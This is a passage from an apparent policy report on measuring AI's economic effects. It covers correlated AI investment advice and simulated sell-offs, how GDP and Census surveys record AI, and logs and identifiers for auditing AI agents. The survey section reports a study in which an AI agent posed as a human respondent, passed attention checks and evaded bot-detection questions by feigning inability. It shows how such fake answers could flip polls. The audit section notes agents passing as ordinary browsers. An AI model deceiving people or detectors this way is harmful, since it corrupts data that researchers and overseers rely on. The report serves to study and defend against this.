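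Suppose each client's adviser gives an assessment of a share, with a variance of 1. A fraction h of that variance comes from factors specific to the client, such as personal circumstances mentioned in the conversation. The remaining 1 − h comes from the model. Of that remainder, a fraction c is common to all providers' models and 1 − c is specific to one provider.

Two clients with the same provider have everything but the client-specific part in common, so the correlation between their views is 1 − h. If they use different providers, they have only the part common to all models, and the correlation is (1 − h)c. The chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider is H, the sum of the squares of the providers' market shares. The average correlation is therefore

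r = (1 − h)H + (1 − h)c(1 − H) = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]

For a large population, the number of equivalent independent agents approaches 1/r, so

effective number = 1 ÷ {(1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H]}

One provider had 80.5 per cent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. With c = 0.48 and h = 0.4,

effective number = 1 ÷ {0.6 × [0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66]} ≈ 2.0

The clients would then be equivalent to about two independent investors. Splitting the market among a vast number of tiny providers would bring H close to zero but raise the effective number only to about 3.5, because the models would still share part of their views. In earlier work that Kohli cites, sentiment scores from two leading models had a correlation of 0.78. With that value for c, even perfect provider diversity would give an effective number of only about 2.1.

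The least certain input is h. Kohli assumes a value of 0.4 that is not based on a measurement, and elsewhere uses values from 0.2 to 0.9. Varying h across that range, with the other inputs unchanged, moves the effective number between 1.5 and 12. The provider shares are also rough, because they describe everyone who uses a chatbot rather than people who ask one where to invest. Companies' spending on models is less concentrated, with an H of about 0.28, which gives an effective number of 2.7.

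### Estimating correlation from noisy totals

A supervisor could measure how alike clients' trades are instead of guessing h, and Kohli proposes a way to do this without seeing any client's trades. Each advisory platform divides each client's net purchase or sale for the day by the typical size of that client's trades, which gives results with an average of 0 and a variance of 1 for each client. The platform adds up its clients' results, and the platforms' sums are combined into one total, S, for all N clients.

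The variance formula gives the average of S² over many days as N + N(N − 1)r, so

effective number = N² ÷ average of S²

S is typically about 1,000 with a million independent clients, but about 707,000 if those clients behave like two investors. The difference is so large that the supervisor needs only the totals to distinguish the two cases.

A platform's sum can still be a commercial secret. Secure aggregation hides it by having every pair of platforms agree on a random number. One platform adds the number to the sum it reports, and the other subtracts it from its own. In the example below, A and B have agreed on 300, A and C on 70, and B and C on 500.

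| Platform | True sum | Random numbers | Reported sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +300, +70 | 410 |
| B | −10 | −300, +500 | 190 |
| C | 25 | −70, −500 | −545 |
| All | 55 | 0 | 55 |

The random numbers cancel in the total, and the supervisor learns only that total. In practice, the random numbers would be far larger than the true sums, so a single report would reveal nothing.

Even an overall total can give someone away. If everybody else's trades were known, subtracting them would leave the remaining client's. Differential privacy deals with this by adding random noise to the published total. It requires that, for any set of possible results,

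probability with the client's data ≤ e^ε × probability without them + δ

and that the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. In Kohli's strictest setting ε is 0.5, so including one client can make a result at most about 1.65 times as likely, apart from a δ of 1 in 100,000.

Suppose that each client can add or subtract at most 3 on any day, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1,000. Someone who added up five years of daily totals would be looking for a client's contribution of at most 3,780, hidden in noise that typically adds up to about 35,500. The supervisor knows the variance of the noise and can subtract it:

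effective number = N² ÷ (average of squared noisy totals − variance of the noise)

When a million clients behave like two investors, the noise adds a negligible one million to an average square of 500 billion. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, Kohli found that the noise changed the estimate by a median of 0.2 per cent.

Having too few days of data is a bigger problem than noise. By Kohli's formula, the estimate's relative standard error after T days is about √(2/T), which is about 4 per cent for five years of trading but 32 per cent for 20 trading days. If clients traded independently in calm months and together during a crash, an average over a long period would obscure the change, and one over a short period would be unreliable.

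### A simulated wave of selling

A supervisor who knows that clients think alike still doesn't know whether they will all sell. Kohli studied this question by simulating advisers trading 20 large American shares, with underlying price movements drawn from real returns between 1990 and 2022. The advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models.

Half of the clients have a volatility target, which reduces their holdings when prices become more erratic. Thirty per cent have a rule that automatically halves their holdings after a loss of more than 15 per cent from the peak. The resulting sales push prices down, which makes the market appear more volatile and increases losses, so these rules trigger more sales. Clients also consult their advisers more often after large market moves.

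Kohli measures the danger by how far the advisers' trades push the market down over five days in the worst 1 per cent of cases. The fall was 0.62 per cent when the advisers managed 1 per cent of the market, 1.41 per cent when they managed 5 per cent, and 2.16 per cent at 15 per cent. These falls were roughly one and a half to two times as large as those caused by an older kind of automated adviser that used the same market views but reviewed each client only once a month.

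The advisers' selling barely raised the market's annual volatility because it was concentrated in a few short episodes. Volatility was 19.5 per cent without the advisers and 19.7 per cent when they managed 15 per cent of the market. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with advisers managing 10 per cent of the market, they deepened a fall of 39.7 per cent by almost 9 percentage points. In a replay of the longer 2008 decline, they sold early and bought back before the bottom, which made the final fall slightly smaller.

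The worst falls did not get larger as provider concentration rose, although concentration lowers the effective number of decision-makers. Most shared views made clients swap one share for another. This crowded them into the same shares but took little money out of the market as a whole, whereas the risk rules made them sell everything.

This also explains much of the apparent conflict with Ross and colleagues. Their market had only one stock, so traders who all disliked it had nothing else to buy, and their shared opinion moved the entire market.

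Concentration mattered in Kohli's simulation when misinformation affected a single provider. The market fell by 1.05 per cent if that provider served 80 per cent of clients, and by 0.19 per cent if it served 10 per cent. When the misinformation reached every provider, having more providers made almost no difference.

### Testing the fragility index

Kohli combines what a supervisor could observe into a fragility index:

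fragility index = Y × σ × √q ÷ (1 − κ)

Here σ is the market's daily volatility, and q is the standard deviation of the advisers' combined net trading, as a fraction of the day's volume. Y measures how strongly such trading moves prices, and κ is the loop gain. Quadrupling net trading therefore doubles the index, if nothing else changes.

To test it, Kohli generated 240 simulated economies that differed in their number of providers, risk rules, market conditions and other features, and ran each for five years. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each run and measured the worst falls in the second half. Kohli then fitted the relationship between the two in 160 economies and used it to predict the worst falls in the other 80.

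| Measure from the first half | Variation explained in the second half |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 56% |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 56% |
| Standard deviation of the advisers' net trading (q) | 35% |
| Advisers' share of the market | 23% |
| Correlation of clients' views | 12% |
| Correlation of clients' trades | 1% |
| Provider concentration (H) | none |

The correlation that secure aggregation can reveal was almost useless for this purpose, because dividing each client's trades by their typical size removes information about how much money is moving. A million clients who each sell one share at the same time look the same as a million who each sell everything. Ross and colleagues call for audits of correlation across models, but an audit that left out the amounts could miss the danger or raise a false alarm. Secure aggregation would be more useful for adding up the money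 that flows in and out, which the fragility index requires.

The index's predictions were still imprecise, with an average error of 0.39 percentage points against a median fall of 0.87 per cent. The loop gain added nothing to the predictions, because the simulated price impact grows more slowly as trades get larger, which kept the gain small. Kohli expects the gain to matter only when the market is close to a runaway fall.

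The test is also partly circular. The index uses the same square-root rule for price impact that sets prices in the simulation, which gave it an advantage it might not have in a real market. Each simulated economy also kept the same settings for all five years, whereas real advisers change whenever a company updates its model or risk rules, making past behaviour a worse guide to the future. The 56 per cent result supports paying more attention to the amount of synchronised trading than to the number of providers, but it is not the accuracy a supervisor should expect.

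### Which remedies worked

Kohli then tested several remedies by running pairs of simulations that were identical except for the remedy. In the table, client welfare is the yearly return after allowing for risk and trading costs.

| Remedy | Change in the worst falls | Change in client welfare, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | 0% | +0.03 |
| Views that depend more on the client (h = 0.8) | +6% | +0.41 |
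| Large random changes to each client's view | +12% | −2.26 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 |
| A cap on the advisers' trading in busy periods | −35% | 0.00 |
| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% | −0.02 |
| Slower trades, the cap and different settings together | −63% | +0.36 |

The remedies that worked all changed when or how much the advisers traded. Adding providers had no effect, and random changes to views made clients trade so much that costs used up their returns. Under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, the combined remedy still reduced the worst falls by 59 to 70 per cent. Its benefit to clients was less reliable, because Kohli could not distinguish the change in welfare from zero in those runs.

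Supervisors would need to match the remedy to the rule that causes the selling. Different settings reduced the worst falls by 65 per cent when every client had a volatility target, but had no clear effect when every client had a loss limit, where slower trading worked better. Kohli's simplified theory had predicted the reverse, which is a reason to test remedies in detailed simulations before imposing them.

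Different settings also raise a question of fairness that can't be settled by looking at average results. Two clients with the same savings and risk tolerance would sell at different times, and one would lose more. An adviser would have to justify the difference to that client.

The cap depends on quick and accurate totals. With 10 million clients, a cap that relied on noisy private totals worked as well as one that relied on exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise increased the share of days on which the cap was triggered by 23 percentage points. A small market would have to accept weaker privacy or slower measurement.

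### Which trades platforms would report

All these results come from a simulation by one independent researcher, Kohli, who used Anthropic's Claude to help with the software and the writing. Kohli has released the code and the raw results, so others can check them. Nobody can yet compare them with real trading by AI advisers, because large-scale data on such trading do not exist. The British survey suggests that supervisors still have time to start collecting this data before such trading becomes common.

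Platforms would first have to decide which trades count as AI-driven. An order that an agent places by itself clearly does. But a person may ask a chatbot what to buy and then place the order with an ordinary broker, who sees nothing unusual. In a March 2026 survey of 938 American investors that Kohli cites, 62 per cent used AI tools for investment decisions. The chatbot market shares behind the effective number of 2.0 largely reflect use by people like these, but their trades would be missing from the platforms' totals.

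The platforms would also have to take part. Most of the AI data collection that the Financial Stability Board surveyed was voluntary, and one large platform that stayed out could leave a serious gap. Secure aggregation also makes mistakes harder to find, because a supervisor who sees only the total cannot tell which platform misplaced a decimal point. The American audit trail, by contrast, catches some errors by comparing reports from both sides of an order. Supervisors could inspect a sample of each platform's records, but that would give up some of the secrecy.

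Labelling trades by the rule that triggered them would avoid part of this difficulty. In Kohli's simulation, volatility targets and loss limits cause much of the selling, and such rules are older than language models. In October 1987, investors used formulas of this type to manage $60 billion to $90 billion of American shares, and the formulas triggered sales as the market crashed. A platform knows when one of its automatic rules has placed an order, even if it can't tell how much an AI model influenced a client. Supervisors could collect data on the total sales triggered by each kind of rule, whether or not AI is involved, and so keep the technology-neutral approach that many of them prefer.

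## How economic statistics record AI activity

Official statistics cover far more of the economy than any financial supervisor does. They record what firms buy, sell and charge, but contain hardly anything about how one firm's software affects another's.

### One kitchen and a million messages

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up the value added by every producer in a country:

value added = sales − purchases from other firms that production uses up

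Suppose a company sells a fitted kitchen for $10,000. It spends $6,000 on materials and $200 on computing, and its AI agents exchange a million messages while they design the kitchen, order the parts and book the fitters. The company's value added is $3,800. The messages affect these figures only through the computing bill. If the agents ran on the company's own machines, the messages would add little to its recorded purchases except some electricity.

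Now suppose the company buys the design from another firm for $1,000, and that firm pays for the computing.

| | The company does everything | The company buys the design |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen company's sales | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Kitchen company's purchases | $6,200 | $7,000 |
| Design firm's sales | – | $1,000 |
| Design firm's purchases | – | $200 |
| Total sales | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Total value added | $3,800 | $3,800 |

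Some of the messages now pass between two firms, and one invoices the other $1,000 for the design. Statistical agencies compile such sales by industry in input-output tables, so a boom in paid services between firms would eventually appear in them. But the invoice records only a price. GDP is the same whether one firm or two do the work, because subtracting each firm's purchases from its output avoids counting the design twice.

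GDP excludes sales of goods and services that other firms use up as inputs, so it can hide a feedback loop between AI agents. If two firms' agents each sold the other a $100 report every minute, they would add $288,000 a day to total sales and nothing to GDP.

Many links between AI systems involve no payment, so even sales figures don't record them. A pricing program reads a rival's price for free, and a screening program reads an applicant's letter for free.

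Price indexes come a little closer to recording AI activity, since they track prices, which programs can set directly. A fuel price index would rise if petrol margins rose after rival stations adopted new software, but a tax or a refinery fire could cause the same rise. Prices can also change faster than collectors record them. German stations changed their prices 22 times a day in January 2026, so a collector who noted one price a month would see about one in 660.

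Productivity figures don't show causes either. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts growth in American output per hour at roughly 2.5 per cent over the four quarters to early 2026. A broader measure, which removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder, grew by only 0.07 per cent.

### An "AI economy" that grows by 2,000 per cent a year

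In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) tried to combine AI activity that national accounts scatter across cloud computing, software and other industries. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia, and Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada. Korinek also works at Anthropic, but Clark, who is at Anthropic too, writes in *Import AI 459* that most of the research predates Korinek's job there and was separate from it.

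The two economists began with the electricity that American data centres use for AI. They converted it into hours of use for each type of chip and multiplied the hours by rental prices. They estimated that spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They then assumed that half the computing went to inference, which means running finished models, and half to training and research.

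Spending alone doesn't show how much AI people got for their money. Statisticians have long had this problem with computers, and they deal with it by estimating what a machine with fixed characteristics would cost each year. The Conversable Economist blog post *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) reports that in the American consumer price index, the price of a computer equivalent to a standard 2005 model fell by about three-quarters by 2018. Spending didn't fall by that much because buyers bought better computers.

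Korinek and McKelvey grouped AI models by their scores on standard tests and tracked the lowest price in each group on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token fell about 35-fold a year, or 97 per cent. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of an equally good answer fell about 16-fold a year, for example from $10 to about 63 cents.

In 2024 spending grew 2.45-fold. The growth in quality-adjusted inference is therefore

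2.45 × 16 ≈ 39-fold

For training, they used an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by roughly two-thirds a year.

| Growth over the previous year | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 145% | 142% |
| Computing capacity | 212% | 214% |
| Quality-adjusted inference | 3,798% | 3,754% |
| Quality-adjusted training | 782% | 788% |
| Quality-adjusted AI production | 2,290% | 2,271% |

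Revenue grows much more slowly than output because prices fall. Customers who receive 39 times as much at a sixteenth of the price per unit pay only about 2.4 times as much. Computer chips followed the same pattern for decades, as each generation delivered far more computing per dollar and the industry's share of GDP stayed small.

Most AI output goes to firms that use it to make something else, so the prices of products such as kitchens, loans and software already include its value. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all of AI's quality gains had passed directly into final products, American GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They call this an upper bound and don't claim that the current measurement error is large enough to matter much for GDP.

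### How much the 2,000 per cent can bear

The figure for AI production is a simple average of the inference and training rates because the economists assume that computing is split equally between the two. They say that data on the split are extremely limited. If inference accounted for 30 per cent of spending, the same method would give about 1,690 per cent for 2024, and at 70 per cent it would give about 2,890 per cent. The result also depends on the averaging method. A Fisher index, which the American national accounts use, would combine the same two rates into about 1,750 per cent.

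The price measure has a bigger effect. It tracks the cheapest model in each group, whether or not most customers switch to it. If the price customers paid for equal quality had only halved each year, inference would have grown by 390 per cent in 2024 instead of 3,798 per cent.

Conversable Economist raises the more basic objection that quality adjustment measures what producers supply rather than what buyers value. Extra speed and power may be very valuable up to some point but add little value beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain. A review note, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, proposes treating the growth rates as signals of productive capacity, not of welfare or ordinary GDP, and publishing them with ranges.

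One paper estimates an "AI GDP" by treating AI production as a separate economy that imports electricity and labour and exports AI services. In current dollars, this was about $250 billion in 2025, comparable to the revenue of American passenger airlines. In 2023 prices, it was $31 trillion, more than the entire American economy produced in 2023, though nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices.

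The island estimate has one advantage over GDP for studying interaction. It starts from electricity and chips, so it includes the computing behind the kitchen company's million messages and behind free chatbots. But it would count useless messages as output along with useful ones, and it can't show which systems exchanged them.

### AI as an item under software

The System of National Accounts, the international standard for measuring GDP, had its previous major revision in 2008. The UN Statistical Commission unanimously adopted a new version in March 2025, according to Finance Middle East's *New global economic measurement standards expand to cover AI*. The IMF, the UN, the World Bank, the European Commission and the OECD led the work, and national statistical agencies must implement it.

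The 2025 System of National Accounts lists AI as a separate "of which" item within computer software, according to the IMF slides *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. Data and databases form a separate category. Statistical agencies value purchased AI at its market price and AI that a firm builds for itself at its production cost.

Because the accounts value in-house software at cost, a purchasing agent that a company builds for $50,000 is recorded as a $50,000 asset, even if it saves the company $5 million. If coding agents then let the company build the next one for $5,000, recorded investment falls by 90 per cent unless statisticians also adjust the price.

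According to the UN Statistics Division, the standard counts data only if they are digital and bring an economic benefit in production. A firm's log of its agents' messages could qualify if the firm used it to improve purchasing. The accounts would record the log as a sum of money, which would not show who sent what to whom.

So far the effect on GDP looks small. *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, gives experimental estimates of the data that firms produce for their own use. Including them in GDP raises its average growth from 2002 to 2024 by 0.07 percentage points a year. The IMF's slides list similar experiments on the value of AI software as a high-priority next step.

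### Asking firms whether they use AI

The most frequent official figures on AI use come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau divides a sample of about 1.2 million nonfarm employers into six groups of about 200,000 and contacts one group every two weeks, so it contacts each firm once every 12 weeks for a year. Answering is voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of around 10 per cent for the winter of 2025–26.

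In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 per cent of firms had used AI, according to a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) used data up to early October to calculate an average over recent surveys of 40.7 per cent for firms with at least 250 employees.

These figures depend on how the question is worded. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked firms about using AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10 per cent said yes. Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment* that the share jumped to about 18 per cent when the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function. Willison's chart leaves a gap at that point because the two series are not comparable.

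Another change came in October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The legal definition stayed the same, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), but the Bureau also gave firms a new list of examples. Measured use was 24.6 per cent in the last survey with the old wording and 24.2 per cent in the first with the new. Results had previously moved by more than that between surveys, so we can conclude little from the drop. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that uncertain answers had risen to 13.9 per cent, though nobody has established that the new name caused this.

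Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Bureau's 18 per cent of firms at the end of 2025 with the roughly 41 per cent of individuals who reported using generative AI for work. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

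Part of the gap comes from what each survey counts. Most firms are small, but large firms employ most of the people. When *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights firms by employment, the 18 per cent figure rises to 32 per cent. Workers also use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it.

### Records held by companies

Some private companies publish figures from their own records instead of surveys. Ramp, which handles business spending, publishes an index of the share of its customers that pay AI companies. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half did in September 2026. The index doesn't capture free tools, AI built into other software, or how heavily firms use AI. It breaks adoption down by supplier, which makes it one of the few regular series relevant to correlated behaviour. Anthropic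 had become the supplier with the most paying firms.

For its Economic Index, which began in February 2025, Anthropic samples what people and programs ask its Claude models to do and matches the requests to tasks in O*NET, the catalogue of occupations. In the September 2025 edition, 77 per cent of the traffic from customers' own software showed automation, mostly with a complete task handed to Claude, compared with about half of the conversations in the Claude app. Anthropic can see the request and the answer, but it usually can't see what the customer's software did next or whose system received the result.

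| Source | Frequency | Coverage | Figure | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Every two weeks | US employers outside farming | 25.0% used AI, to 1 November 2026 | Census Bureau |
| Ramp AI Index | Monthly | Ramp's business customers | More than half paid for AI, September 2026 | Ramp |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Every few months | Samples of Claude use | 77% of software traffic automated, September 2025 edition | Anthropic |
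| Stanford AI Index | Yearly | Data from many other sources | $252.3 billion of corporate AI investment, 2024 | Stanford University |

Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, quote the investment figure in the last row and treat it as a sign of where capital is going. They add that no comparable worldwide data yet exist on the tasks firms delegate to AI, automated settlement, or the completeness of audit logs.

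### Adoption is not interaction

The questionnaire for the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), including its AI supplement, covers the use of AI in 15 business functions, one of which is "Sourcing, supply chains, and purchasing." It also covers tasks that AI took over from employees, AI's effect on employment, and training and equipment. It has no question on whether a program placed an order by itself, which model the firm used, or whether another company's AI was on the other side of the transaction.

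The share of firms that use AI can't fill this gap. If 25 per cent of firms use AI and they trade with others at random, both sides use it in

0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625

or about 6 per cent of trading relationships. If AI users mostly trade with one another, the share could approach 25 per cent. If they mostly sell to firms without AI, it could be close to zero. Growth is just as hard to infer. With random trading, a rise in adoption from 18 to 25 per cent nearly doubles the share of relationships with AI on both sides.

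Firms also report in the survey whether the prices they charge and pay have gone up or down. An analyst could compare the answers of firms that use AI with those of firms that don't, but a difference would not show whether the cause was better information, a pricing product that several firms share, or the kinds of firms that adopt AI.

### When an AI system fills in the survey

Survey researchers assume that a person is answering. Sean Westwood (2025), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested this assumption in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* by building an AI agent that takes on a persona with a given age, education and background. The agent remembers its earlier answers and writes in a style that fits the persona. It passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Other questions were designed to catch machines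 by asking for something that AI does easily and people don't. The agent handled these by pretending it couldn't do the task.

Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers, at about five cents each, would have reversed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 American election. So few were enough because the races were close. In a poll of 1,000 people where one candidate leads by ten respondents, eleven extra answers for the other candidate change the result.

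The study shows what is possible but doesn't measure how often it happens. Panels that pay anyone who signs up online are the most exposed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) explains that the Bureau chooses the firms and sends each an access code. This makes it hard for an outsider to add many invented companies.

A real firm can still hand the form to an agent. That may do no harm, and an agent with access to the accounts could answer better than a busy manager. The danger is that agents may share a tendency to answer in the same way. The survey receives about 20,000 responses in each two-week round, so chance alone would move an estimate of 25 per cent by around 0.3 percentage points, ignoring the survey's weights. If agents filled in 5 per cent of the forms and always reported that the firm used AI, the estimate would rise to 28.75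 per cent, and collecting more responses would not reduce that error.

AI systems also read the results. The site that hosts the FRED Blog offers a connector through which AI services can query its economic database. If pricing agents use published figures to set prices, and other agents answer the next survey, an error can come back round. Suppose that agents overstate expected inflation by one percentage point in every survey, and that 60 per cent of the error in one published figure carries over into the next set of answers. Then

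next error = 1 + 0.6 × present error

which settles at 2.5 percentage points. The loop gain of 0.6 prevents a runaway spiral, but the final error is still two and a half times the one that the agents introduced.

Statisticians could estimate this kind of bias by telephoning a random sample of respondents and repeating the questions. They could also add a box for firms to tick if software completed the form. Honest firms have little reason to hide this, unlike paid panel members.

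### New questions about agents

The simplest addition to a business survey would be a question about whether software placed any orders for the business in the last two weeks without a person's approval. Businesses that answer yes could then estimate what share of their spending went to those orders. British financial firms have answered similar questions about how much autonomy their agents have.

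The main drawback of adding questions to a business survey is the time respondents spend answering them. PolicyRisk's *Census Wants to Keep Asking Businesses About the Future* puts the survey's burden at ten minutes for each of 795,000 respondents, or 132,500 hours in total. An extra half-minute each would add about 6,600 hours. The Census Bureau dropped a possible question about specific uses of AI to keep the burden manageable, even though its first AI supplement had added ten minutes. Substantive changes also need testing, 30 days of public comment and approval from the White House budget office.

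Rare behaviour is also hard to measure with a survey. If agents place orders at 1 per cent of firms, and 1 per cent of the other firms say yes by mistake, about half of the positive answers are wrong. Firms that don't know whether they use AI will struggle to say whether a purchasing system they rent counts as an agent. The question is still worth adding, with a few follow-up calls to measure the mistakes, because it would give a national baseline and raises few new confidentiality problems.

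### Labels on payments

If all payments by AI agents carried a label, as payments through one Mastercard service already do, banks and card networks could count them without asking any firm. A statistical agency could publish the monthly number and value of these payments by industry, and later add the share in which an agent also acted for the seller.

Payment companies would have to pay to adapt their systems and report the data, but other firms would have no forms to fill in. The agency would need to withhold totals where one or two companies dominate, because a company could subtract its own sales from the total to work out a competitor's.

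Payment labels would capture only part of AI activity. When an agent pays with an ordinary card, the payment looks like one made by its owner. Large companies often pay invoices by bank transfer, weeks after an agent placed the order. Labels would also miss free exchanges and all activity inside a firm. Still, labeling is probably the most useful of the proposals for the effort involved, because it records a transaction between two parties and is mostly automatic.

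### Linking company records

Researchers can already match the Census Bureau's confidential survey files to other business records in secure data centres, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the report of an American Economic Association meeting. Matching can show whether firms that adopted AI later hired more people or sold more, but not which firms deal with each other.

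Matching more survey answers would still miss most pairs of buyers and suppliers. If 10 per cent of firms respond, and they do so independently, the chance that both a buyer and its supplier respond is only about 1 per cent, even when both are in the sample. A statistical agency would need records that cover nearly every firm, such as invoices held by a tax authority, linked to survey answers about AI use. It could then check whether suppliers whose customers use the same pricing software raise their prices together.

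Firms would do little extra work, but the confidentiality risk is the highest of any proposal. A map of who buys from whom is a trade secret for almost every company on it. The law governing the Census Bureau's survey allows answers to be used only for statistics and forbids publishing anything that could identify a business. Those protections would also have to cover the linked file, and the agency would need lawful access to the other records.

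Usage logs from AI companies would be an alternative, but the AEA report warns that few companies agree to share data and that those that do may be unrepresentative. If firms that cut jobs after adopting AI rarely take part, research on the rest will understate how disruptive AI is.

A narrower form of reporting would be much cheaper. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, call for satellite accounts, separate tables that accompany GDP without changing it. A handful of large companies could supply the data for these by reporting their computing, its split between training and inference, and their sales. Their reports would replace the weakest assumption behind the 2,000 per cent figure. With so few companies reporting, the agency might have to publish ranges or wait a year to keep each company's figures confidential.

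### Faster releases

Some surveys publish results much sooner than others. One survey's figures for the two weeks to 4 October 2026 came out on 22 October. The Census Bureau's survey of about 350,000 companies, released on 24 November 2026, describes the economy of 2024, according to Newsroom America. Detailed data on AI agents published two years late would describe agents built on models several generations old.

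Publishing statistics faster usually requires fewer checks, smaller samples or more staff. Staff and money are already short, and the AEA report lists funding as a concern. dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker* counted 38 US federal datasets that ended between January 2025 and early October 2026. Adding a question to an existing two-week survey is therefore more realistic than building a new one.

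No official release can keep up with feedback loops between AI systems, since even the slow price spiral of the fly book completed a round every day. A very fast release could also cause trouble. The Bureau publishes its two-week survey at ten o'clock on alternate Thursdays, so every agent watching for the figures receives the same trigger at the same moment. Two weeks is already fast enough for following changes in AI use over months, and extra money would be better spent on checking the survey answers.

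## Identifiers, logs and joint tests for auditing AI agents

Official statistics can include the number of firms that use AI agents, but not what one agent did to another. To find that out, an auditor needs records of the agents' actions, and most of those records belong to the companies that run them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to create such records and open some of them to outsiders: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. It presents these as options that need more study and does not call for their immediate adoption.

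### Three measures

An agent identifier is information attached to an agent's action to show others that an AI agent is involved. In a request to a booking system, it could be an extra line in the header. The simplest identifier shows only that some agent is acting. A more specific one identifies a single running copy and can link to an "agent card", which might list the underlying model, the agent's tools and goals, and the people and companies responsible for it. Someone also has to decide who may see the identifier. For a bank transfer, that could be the bank, the recipient or both.

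Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, usually with another program. The deployer (the company that runs the agent for its users) could hold any payment above a set amount until the user confirms it. A monitor that watches many agents could also look for joint effects, such as prices that move together. Real-time monitoring doesn't require storing the activity, which suits customers with trade secrets. However, a monitor that has to respond immediately will miss problems that take longer to recognise.

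Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs for later study. The deployer can log everything that goes in or out of its own agents. A tool provider, such as a bank or a booking site, receives only the requests sent to its service, but it receives them from many deployers' agents. A bank can therefore notice many agents making identical payments more easily than a deployer can, though the deployer's logs are more useful for explaining why an agent made a particular payment.

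| Record | Who could hold it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Whoever receives the request or payment | What the user asked for |
| Monitoring alert | Deployer or tool provider | Harm that builds up slowly |
| Deployer's log | Deployer | What other companies' agents did |
| Tool provider's log | Tool provider | Why the agent made the request |

### Agents on private machines

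These measures work best when a company stands between the user and the agent. Someone who downloads an open model and runs an agent at home is both user and deployer, and can switch off the log or delete it.

Chan and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. Cloud companies can recognise very large deployments by how much computing they use, and could ask those customers to prove that they keep logs or use identifiers. This would miss an agent running on a desktop computer. Tool providers could refuse requests from agents without identifiers, which would affect even a desktop agent whenever it needed to use a bank or a shop.

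An agent can avoid that check by using a website the way a person does, and some commercial agents already pass for ordinary browsers. A site could require proof that a human is present, but agents may learn to forge it, and honest visitors would give up some privacy.

### What companies have built since 2024

Identifiers have advanced the most. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs each web request with a secret key, and any site can use the matching public key to confirm that the request is genuine. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, checks such signatures for its customers. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. In China, a national standards committee is drafting a code for agent identities, and the internet regulator has called for a central register of agents.

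A signature shows which agent sent a request but not necessarily who originally asked for it. When one agent gives part of a job to another, the record has to preserve the whole chain of delegation. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol for communication between agents, each usage record lists every agent in the chain, back to the original operator's agent. *OpenAgenet* (2026), another proposal, lets intermediate systems add their own tracking numbers but requires them to keep the original. Reid and colleagues recommend a persistent identifier for each running copy, because an identifier for the model alone would be the same for every copy.

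Most monitoring tools work inside a single company's system, and monitoring across companies is much less developed. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises software records, is defining common names for the steps an agent takes. Shared names would make two companies' logs easier to compare, but would not give anyone the right to see both.

### One laptop, paid for twice

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a purchase in which a user's agent finds a merchant's agent, checks its identity, agrees to buy a laptop and pays. Suppose a third agent handles the payment and a different company runs each agent. The user wants one laptop for at most $1,200, and the payment agent is slow that day.

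| Time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Buyer | Starts task W7: one laptop, limit $1,200 |
| 10:00:02 | Seller | Sends offer F3: $1,100 |
| 10:00:05 | Buyer | Accepts F3 and sends payment request P1 |
| 10:00:06 | Seller | Records an order |
| 10:00:35 | Buyer | Has no confirmation, so accepts F3 again and sends P2 |
| 10:00:36 | Seller | Records another order |
| 10:00:40 | Payment | Pays P1: $1,100 |
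| 10:00:42 | Payment | Pays P2: $1,100 |

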